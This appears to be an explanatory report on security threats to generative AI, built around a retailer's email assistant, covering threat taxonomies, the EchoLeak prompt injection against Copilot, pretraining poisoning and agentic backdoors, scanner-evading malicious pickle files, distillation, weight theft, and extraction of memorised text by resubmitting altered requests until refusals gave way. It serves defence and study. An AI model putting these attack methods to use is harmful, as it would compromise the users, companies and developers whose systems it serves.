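| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A consequence |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A weakness: more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | A route: outside models, training data and other components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A weakness, and the bill or outage that follows from it |
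| 7 | Misinformation | A consequence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A consequence: outsiders learn the system prompt or similar material |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A weakness in how the system stores and searches text for retrieval |
| 10 | Improper output handling | A weakness: other software trusts what the model produces |

The ninth category involves embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. Retrieval systems compare these lists to find documents similar to a question. SC Media reports that when a shared service poorly separates its customers' stored embeddings, one customer can infer what is in another's documents, even if the login controls work properly.

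Many security failures involve several categories in sequence. For example, a prompt injection can exploit excessive agency and lead to sensitive information disclosure. If the retailer assigned each category to a different employee, three of them could end up working on the same leak. The one responsible for disclosure could prevent it only by fixing one of its causes, which would be a colleague's responsibility.

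Reddy and Gujral divide the EchoLeak attack into six steps and match them to five categories of OWASP's 2023 list, including prompt injection and overreliance, which covers users trusting a model too much. The 2026 list has no category called overreliance, but EchoLeak still clearly falls under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling.

Excessive agency is a more debatable category. Reddy and Gujral apply it to the step where Copilot retrieved an outsider's email and put it in the same context as internal documents. Copilot had only the employee's own access, and an email assistant has to read email. But it didn't need to combine a stranger's message with confidential files to answer a question about the files, so the category fits if the excess lay in how Copilot mixed its sources.

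OWASP's list mixes causes and consequences, which makes it awkward as a classification, but it is still very useful to developers because most of the categories suggest something to change. For hidden context exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover the system prompt, to keep passwords out of it, and not to rely on it alone to enforce a rule. The retailer, which put its €50 refund limit in the system prompt, should move that limit into the refund tool, where it will still apply even if a customer gets the model to offer €500.

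The list is also ranked, and each position reflects a judgement about priority across many organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although fairly few incidents have been recorded. A retailer whose website displays the assistant's replies without checking them may be at greater risk from the tenth threat on the list than from prompt injection.

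### Adding harmful content

NIST, MITRE and OWASP all concentrate on security. A company that runs a chatbot also has to worry about offensive or dangerous replies, which a separate team often handles. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) try to put both kinds of problem in one scheme. They argue that attackers combine the two, for example by using a technical trick to make a model produce hate speech or malicious software.

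The security half of the scheme has four levels. The first lists 19 objectives an attacker might have, the second 40 techniques, and the third 112 more specific subtechniques. The fourth is for procedures, the exact tools and wording an attacker uses, but Chang and colleagues don't catalogue these because they are so numerous and change so quickly. The other half of the scheme lists 25 types of harmful content, 16 of them under safety harms and toxicity, a group that ranges from profanity to chemical and nuclear weapons.

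The combination helps most with testing. Suppose a customer gets the retailer's assistant to write a racist reply and posts a picture of it online. In NIST's scheme this is simply misuse. A tester using Cisco's scheme would record both the method, such as a jailbreak (input that gets a model to break its own rules), and the type of content, then check whether the same method also produces threats or fraudulent advice. Ten methods and 25 types of content make 250 combinations to test, though a furniture shop could reasonably skip some of them.

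Some of the content categories, including hallucinations and unauthorised medical, legal or financial advice, don't need an attacker. The retailer can use them to classify an invented returns policy, which is outside NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective to keep the numbering tidy, though they acknowledge that many techniques serve several. They put "detection evasion" under supply chain compromise, though they say it helps with nearly every other objective. Someone who looked up only the techniques listed under data theft would miss it. Classifying EchoLeak raises a similar problem. The scheme puts prompt injection under "goal hijacking", which describes what happened to Copilot, but the attacker wanted data. One could also record the leaked details on the content side, which has a category for privacy.

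Chang and colleagues compare their framework with the others on seven points, and only theirs gets full marks on all seven. This is a supplier's assessment of its own work, and one of the marks against ATLAS is out of date. The comparison gives ATLAS no credit for covering tools and multi-agent systems, but MITRE's July 2026 release includes many attacks on agents that use tools, such as the coding assistant Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw.

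### Sorting by the part under attack

The simplest principle is to sort threats by the part of the system they target. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the software around it, though they don't use these as their main headings. The main headings in IBM's 2024 framework for securing generative AI and in ADMIn, a threat-modelling method, are data, the model, and its use or input.

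People can apply this scheme without knowing the names of any attacks. The retailer's staff can ask who might steal or alter the order records, then do the same for the product descriptions, the outside model and the refund tool. A colleague from customer service may be as good at this as a security specialist, and may know about a shared folder that the specialist doesn't.

The drawback is that "attack" can mean several things. In EchoLeak, the attacker put something into Copilot's input, misled the model, and stole data. The attack could correctly be classified by where it entered, what it exploited, or what the company lost. Poisoning is similarly ambiguous, since the attacker changes the training data in order to change the model. Two careful people could therefore sort the same list differently unless they first agreed on which basis to use.

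The headings also leave out the attacker's purpose. "Somebody alters our product descriptions" could be a prank, a way of stealing payments or a competitor's attempt to make the assistant recommend another shop. These differ widely in likelihood and cost, so the retailer needs to include the purpose in each entry.

### Why the totals can't be added

The catalogues overlap, so adding up their entries doesn't give the number of distinct threats. NIST's generative index has 13 distinct attacks, MITRE (2026) had 101 techniques in the May release of ATLAS, OWASP has ten categories and Cisco has 40 techniques. The total is 164, but prompt injection is in all four lists, and Cisco divides it among several techniques.

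Removing duplicates would solve the problem if the lists contained the same kind of thing. For two lists A and B, the number of different items would be

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where the last term is the number of items in both. But that term has no clear value here. Sending an email is a step in an attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a property of the software before anyone attacks it. All three were arguably present in EchoLeak, yet none of them is a duplicate of another.

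Incident counts have the same problem. EchoLeak is one privacy compromise in NIST's scheme, at least five steps in MITRE's, and three or four categories in OWASP's. A dashboard that added these labels together would count one flaw nine or ten times. The retailer could still compare this year's total with last year's if it used one scheme and the categories stayed the same. OWASP's categories have changed since 2023, so even comparing totals within its scheme needs care.

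Percentages of categories covered can be just as misleading. A vendor that "covers 80% of the OWASP Top 10" might have left out prompt injection and excessive agency, which would be most of the danger for an email assistant.

Published mappings between catalogues help people find related entries. According to SC Media, OWASP has mapped its ten risks to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, including ATLAS and ATT&CK. An engineer who finds "excessive agency" in OWASP's list can use the mapping to look up how attackers have exploited it. But one category may correspond to a dozen techniques, and one technique to several categories, so a count of entries in one catalogue can't be converted into a count in another.

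### Model, data and users

The retailer's inventory needs one entry for each scenario, however many catalogue headings apply to it. Each entry can carry NIST, MITRE and OWASP labels for reference. For most organisations, the best way to arrange the entries is a version of sorting by parts, with three headings: the model, the data, and the users together with any systems the model can act on.

One reason to sort threats by the part of the system they affect is that different people can do something about each part. The retailer's supplier controls most of what happens to the model, so the retailer influences it largely through contracts, testing and the choice of supplier. The retailer's database and privacy staff look after the order records and product files. The engineers who built the assistant decide what the refund tool will accept, and customer service deals with the people who receive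 the replies. Sorting threats by the attacker's goal would scatter each group's work across the whole inventory.

These headings should also stay useful as attackers invent new techniques every month, because the retailer will have a model, data and customers for as long as it runs an assistant. They apply to accidents as well as attacks.

Users and connected systems share a category because when a tool does damage, it is usually acting for a person or harming one. For example, if an attacker makes the assistant change a delivery address, the system records a valid change, but the customer doesn't receive the table they ordered. The category is broad, and a company whose agents run factory equipment might want to split it.

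One attack often crosses all three headings, which is the weak point of this arrangement. A sensible rule is to file each scenario under the heading where it does the most damage and to note how the attack gets in and what it exploits. Under that rule, EchoLeak goes under data, with a note that it arrives by email and works by misleading the model. The retailer could do the same with the stranger's email that extracts another customer's order.

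The rule determines where the entry goes, but someone also has to be responsible for the entire route. Before EchoLeak, the model team could have pointed to a classifier for injected instructions, the data team to the fact that Copilot opened only files the employee was entitled to read, and the display team to its list of approved domains. Each team would have been right about its own part, but the email would still have got the data out.

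## What threatens the model itself?

The furniture retailer's inventory starts with the model, the part of the email assistant that the retailer knows least about. An attacker could corrupt what the model learns, tamper with the files and software that deliver it, or copy it. Because the retailer rents its model, most of these attacks would happen at another company, but they could still harm the retailer's customers.

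### How a model learns a backdoor

During pre-training, the model incurs a penalty for each token, which depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

−log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The penalty is small if that probability was high. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total penalty.

An attacker could publish web pages that each contain some ordinary text, then an odd phrase, then gibberish. If a developer includes these pages in the training data, the model can reduce its prediction error on them by learning to produce gibberish after the phrase, which then acts as a trigger. Hardly any other pages contain the phrase, so training on the rest of the web does little to weaken the association.

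The attacker doesn't have to own a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that many sites let outsiders add content to their pages. Earlier research concentrated on narrower sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. The planted text must still get through the developer's filtering, which removes much of what web crawlers collect.

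### How few documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

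The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). At each size they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean data. At the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of real text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning the model first.

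The researchers measured perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as was previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

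Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than the share. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

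In the fine-tuning experiment, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. When a retailer trains its assistant on old customer emails, the customer writes only the request. A contractor who prepares the retailer's example answers would be in a much better position to plant a backdoor.

The figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with gibberish and with switching to French, a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and how far training had progressed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the most advanced models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues themselves left open whether a backdoor would survive the later training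 that turns a raw model into an assistant, and whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer.

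The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff would supply in their normal work, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything after the poisoning.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the harmful command. Others looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that the command belonged with the trigger. The notes worked better in most of the tests, and they are harder to filter out because they lack the distinctive layout of a chat transcript.

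With the notes, the backdoor survived the clean training. The researchers ran the agent 32 times for each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one run produced the harmful command.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues justify counting this way by noting that a working agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try, since a score of 92.7% over 32 runs is compatible with a success rate of about 8% per run.

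The main experiment also used far more poison than the 2025 study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. When the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment, the largest model still ran the command in some tests. Success in some tests is weaker evidence than a backdoor that works reliably. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can plant a dependable backdoor of this kind in a leading commercial model.

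### Why backdoors are hard to find

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general ability (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). The poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of clean requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of runs on attack requests with the trigger removed.

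Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens. A tester could try likely ones, such as the company's own name, and this would be worthwhile when testing an agent with powerful tools.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that handle images as well as text, sorts defences against poisoning by when the defender applies them. Before training, developers can remove suspicious documents. During training, they can try to give more reliable examples more influence. After training, with access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data, they can look for signs of poisoning or train the unwanted behaviour away.

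Filtering and further training on clean data both have limits. An attacker who expected a filter to remove 99% of poisoned documents could publish 25,000 so that 250 got through. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. The agent backdoor survived a full course of clean fine-tuning, so developers can't assume that routine later training will remove backdoors the model learned from web data.

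Customers who rent a model can't use most of these defences, because they see neither the training data nor the weights. They can still limit what a backdoor could do by restricting the model's tools. The retailer's assistant has no tool for running programs, so the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would produce only a strange reply. A backdoor that called the refund tool would cost the retailer money, up to whatever limit the tool itself enforces.

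### Tampered models and software

An attacker can also tamper with a model after training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them. Zhang and colleagues note that people can modify such models with little outside oversight, and that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can weaken or remove their safety training. An attacker could upload an altered copy under a plausible name and wait for companies to install it, without having to influence the original developer's training data or get past its filters.

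A model file may also contain code that attacks the computer that opens it. Developers have often shared models in pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when somebody loads the file. Those instructions can include running a program, so an engineer who loads a downloaded model just to inspect it could give an attacker control of a work computer.

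In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs documented a case it called nullifAI. It had found two models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that connected the computer loading them to an outside server and gave whoever ran the server control of that computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file. The attacker had damaged the files just after the malicious instructions, which stopped the scanner from analysing them properly. Python reads the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of ReversingLabs reporting them. ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a trial of the method than an active attack.

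Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file doesn't run any instructions hidden in it. A company that downloads models should insist on such a format, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights themselves. A digital signature can prove that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

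Attackers can also target the software around the model. A typical AI application depends on dozens of packages (reusable pieces of code that programmers download from public collections). An attacker can publish a malicious package with a name similar to a popular one's, or take over the account of a programmer who maintains a real one. The malicious code runs with the permissions of the application that installs it. Companies can reduce the danger by approving exact versions and checking that the files haven't changed, but this doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious.

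The retailer is still exposed if it rents a model, because the packages it installs to connect the assistant to the supplier can often read the supplier's access key and every email that passes through.

### Copying a model through its answers

The term "model theft" covers two different attacks. An attacker can copy the file of weights and obtain the model itself, or collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation. The second attack is the more common form of model extraction, and it requires only the ability to send the model questions, which any customer has.

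The imitation usually relies on distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. For a collection of questions x and the teacher's answers y, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log P_student(y | x)

This is the same kind of penalty as in pre-training, applied to the teacher's answers instead of web text. The answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

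Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic objected to competitors using it to covertly copy its Claude models. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

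The reported scale then grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave a much higher count for Alibaba over a partly overlapping period, and also gave figures for four other companies.

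| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The counts cover periods that differ too much for a fair ranking of the companies. DeepSeek's daily average, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The counts also measure traffic rather than how much ability each company copied. Anthropic says its research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

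Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint September advisory on large-scale distillation. They named six companies that they said had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025, a discrepancy that needs explaining.

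*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He describes distillation as a widely used technique and the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Both sides agree that the technique is common but disagree about whether these companies obtained the answers legitimately. Outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Still, its accounts are specific enough to justify listing the threat, even if a reader doubts some of the totals.

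### Why blocking the copying is difficult

A single question from a distillation campaign can look like any other customer's. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions about one skill, shared payment methods or heavy use from the moment an account opens. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which a busy company using Claude for legitimate work could easily reach.

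Blocking accounts also has a limited effect. Anthropic reports that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Other laboratories don't need accounts of their own, because they can buy users' conversations from some services that resell access to Claude.

Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models by having Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Some laboratories found ways to recover the reasoning anyway. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method, then scaled up the few that worked. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer could get worse answers and might never learn why.

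Stronger protection on one model can also push attackers towards another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber-security skills of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

### Stealing the weights

An attacker who copies the weights gets everything the model can do, without having to train an imitation. The attacker can also remove its safety training and study it privately for weaknesses, and the developer cannot close the account or take the file back. Copying the weights requires access that is much harder to obtain than the access needed to train an imitation, because the attacker has to reach the machines that store or run the model, perhaps by breaking in, bribing an employee or using their own access as an employee.

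The size of the file offers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store it to one megabyte a second, copying the file over the network would take about 23 days, and someone might notice. The limit would not stop an employee who could remove a storage drive, and the developer can't isolate the weights completely because they must be loaded on the machines that serve customers.

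For planning, it helps to split the probability of theft into stages:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(reaching the weights, given entry) × P(getting them out, given reach)

Two events in October 2026 provide evidence about the first stage.

The first was the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's account, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors say the engineer was not authorised to enter the room. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in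 November that he had pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) covers the same arrest. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone couldn't have copied the weights, but executives may discuss training methods, security arrangements and who has access to what, which could help a competitor or a later thief. If the allegations are true, the case shows that an employee could get past a physical barrier, but it reveals almost nothing about how well the weights are protected.

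The other event was an intrusion at Anthropic. AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said that they had not compromised weights, source code or users' conversations, that it had detected some of the activity itself, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

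Anthropic's account is consistent with a sensible separation between office systems and the machines that hold the weights, but it doesn't prove that the separation would withstand an attacker who spent months on it. Internal messages could help such an attacker choose which employee to deceive. A developer should therefore raise its estimate of how easily someone could get inside, but neither event is much reason to change its estimates for the later stages.

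### Whose list each threat belongs on

A company's inventory should include a threat if the company would suffer the harm, even if only a supplier can prevent the attack. The company's options for dealing with the threat depend on how it obtained the model.

| Threat | Developer of the model | Company that downloads the weights | Company that rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from training | Can examine the training data and the weights | Can examine the weights, but seldom all the data | Can test answers and limit the model's tools |
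| Malicious model file or package | Must check what it uses and what it publishes | Must check files before loading them | Must check the packages that connect to the model |
| Copying through answers | Can monitor accounts and change what answers reveal | Lists it if its fine-tuned version is worth copying | Lists it if its fine-tuned version is worth copying |
| Theft of weights | Must protect every copy | Lists it for its own fine-tuned version | Relies on the supplier's protection |

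The retailer should therefore list backdoors even though it can't inspect how its supplier trained the model. The entry might read "Hidden behaviour in the supplier's model makes the assistant issue refunds when an email contains a trigger". A limit in the refund tool would reduce the loss. Poisoned documents in the retailer's own search files belong under data, since its staff can inspect and correct those files without the supplier's help.

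The retailer should also ask where the supplier gets its training data, how it checks for backdoors, and whether it will announce changes to the model. Even if the contract names a model, a different one may answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Those customers could have tested Kimi thoroughly before signing up and still known very little about the model processing their messages.

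## What threatens the data?

Data can leak from four places in a generative AI system: the weights of a model trained on it, the context, the files the assistant searches, and the outside services employees use. The furniture retailer has customer data in all four. Researchers can measure quite precisely what a model has memorised, but they know much less about what people paste into chatbots.

### Text that a model has memorised

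A model memorises a piece of training data when its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes the two because a model can memorise text that nobody can extract.

Researchers usually measure extraction by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

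This test suits raw models, which continue any text they receive, whereas a chatbot tends to reply to it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by having ChatGPT repeat one word endlessly. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stopped behaving like a chatbot after several hundred repetitions, and that the researchers found training text in its later output.

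That trick worked on early versions of ChatGPT. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a different method on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeded. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

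| Model | Altered requests before one succeeded | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. Newer models may also behave differently. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and people copy and quote a famous novel far more often than an ordinary letter.

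Short matches can make memorisation look more common than it is. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from pages dated after the data ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. But the false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the match rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

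Cooper makes a similar objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book from fine-tuned models. Its headline measure counted matches as short as five words, and the prompts included plot summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper, who also worked on the two studies above, rejects the headline percentages but accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real extraction.

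Some memorised text is too improbable to extract in practice. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of extracting a passage exactly within 100,000 attempts, an attacker needs each attempt to have at least about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen in training. They concluded that the model had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book, but only 12.3% of the book met the 100,000-attempt standard for exact extraction. An attacker who can extract text only through prompts is limited to roughly the smaller figure.

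### Personal details in training data

Email addresses and phone numbers are harder to extract than the text of bestselling books. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model the 100 tokens that preceded each address or number in its training data. The model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Many prompts contained strong clues, such as a person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the researchers excluded these prompts, the success rate fell almost to zero.

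*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found more leakage with a simpler experiment, which prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of the model's training data. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without clues and got very few real details, so the difference probably lies in the models and their data, including how often one company's emails repeat the same addresses.

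This matters to the retailer, which may also fine-tune its model on one company's emails. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal details that appear only in the inputs, which for the retailer would be the customers' side of the correspondence. It finds that fine-tuned models can memorise these details even though they weren't trained to write them. How often a detail appears only partly explains whether a model memorises it. In one collection, the details in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold, so that each training step changed the weights more.

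Developers can reduce this kind of leakage. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a test on more than 700,000 training documents, in which an automated detector found no personal information in the text the models had memorised. Google tested its own models, however, and the result covers only what the detector can recognise. *VaultGemma* (2025) goes further by using differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one example can influence the weights. Google's researchers detected no memorisation in that model but found some in every version of Gemma trained without the method.

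A cheaper option for the retailer is to remove names, addresses and order numbers from its old correspondence before fine-tuning, since the model can learn a polite tone without them.

### Was this text in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text. The attacker already has the text, but knowing that it was in the training data can reveal something private. If the retailer fine-tuned a model only on letters from customers who had fallen behind with payments, anyone who could show that a neighbour's letter was in the set would learn about the neighbour's debt.

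The attacker calculates a score for the text, often from how well the model predicts it, and guesses that the model trained on it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data:

AUC = P(score of training text > score of outside text), counting ties as half

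Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best attack reached an average AUC of only 0.68. The study matched the training and outside texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Many earlier studies compared old texts with new ones, so an attack could score well by recognising the date. When *OLMo-Detect* used mismatched texts, scores for some attacks shifted by up to 0.42.

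An attack that used much more computation did little better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of their own and compared models trained on a text with models that weren't, to learn how training on it changed the score. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Companies often make several passes over a small fine-tuning set, so the retailer's fine-tuned version could be more exposed than the supplier's original.

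Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a developer who has tested for one still needs to test for the other. But membership inference is a minor threat to the email assistant. The attacks that Shi and colleagues tested need details such as the probability of each token, which the assistant doesn't include in its replies.

### What the model reads but the customer doesn't see

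The 2026 edition of OWASP's list replaced the 2025 category "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the web security company Invicti, explains that the old name suggested a narrow problem, an outsider learning the model's instructions. The system prompt is only one of the hidden things a model reads. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* also lists developer instructions, policy documents fetched by retrieval, and descriptions of the tools the model can call.

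Each of these could help an attacker. The description of the refund tool might include an optional field that marks a refund as approved by a manager, and a customer who knew about it could try to get the assistant to fill it in. A retrieved policy might be for staff to refund up to €30 without proof of damage if a customer threatens a bad review. Once that policy is public, the retailer can expect more such threats.

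OWASP therefore treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. According to Invicti, its severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the attacker can do next. A leaked tone-of-voice instruction hardly matters, but a leaked password for the order database is a serious breach in itself.

OWASP extends its advice about the system prompt to all of this hidden text: "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". The model may fail to follow an instruction to keep the text confidential. A filter could block replies that repeat the system prompt, but the attacker might ask for a translation or a summary. Some rules can be worked out without appearing in a reply. A customer could discover the €50 refund limit by requesting a refund of €40, then €50, then €60.

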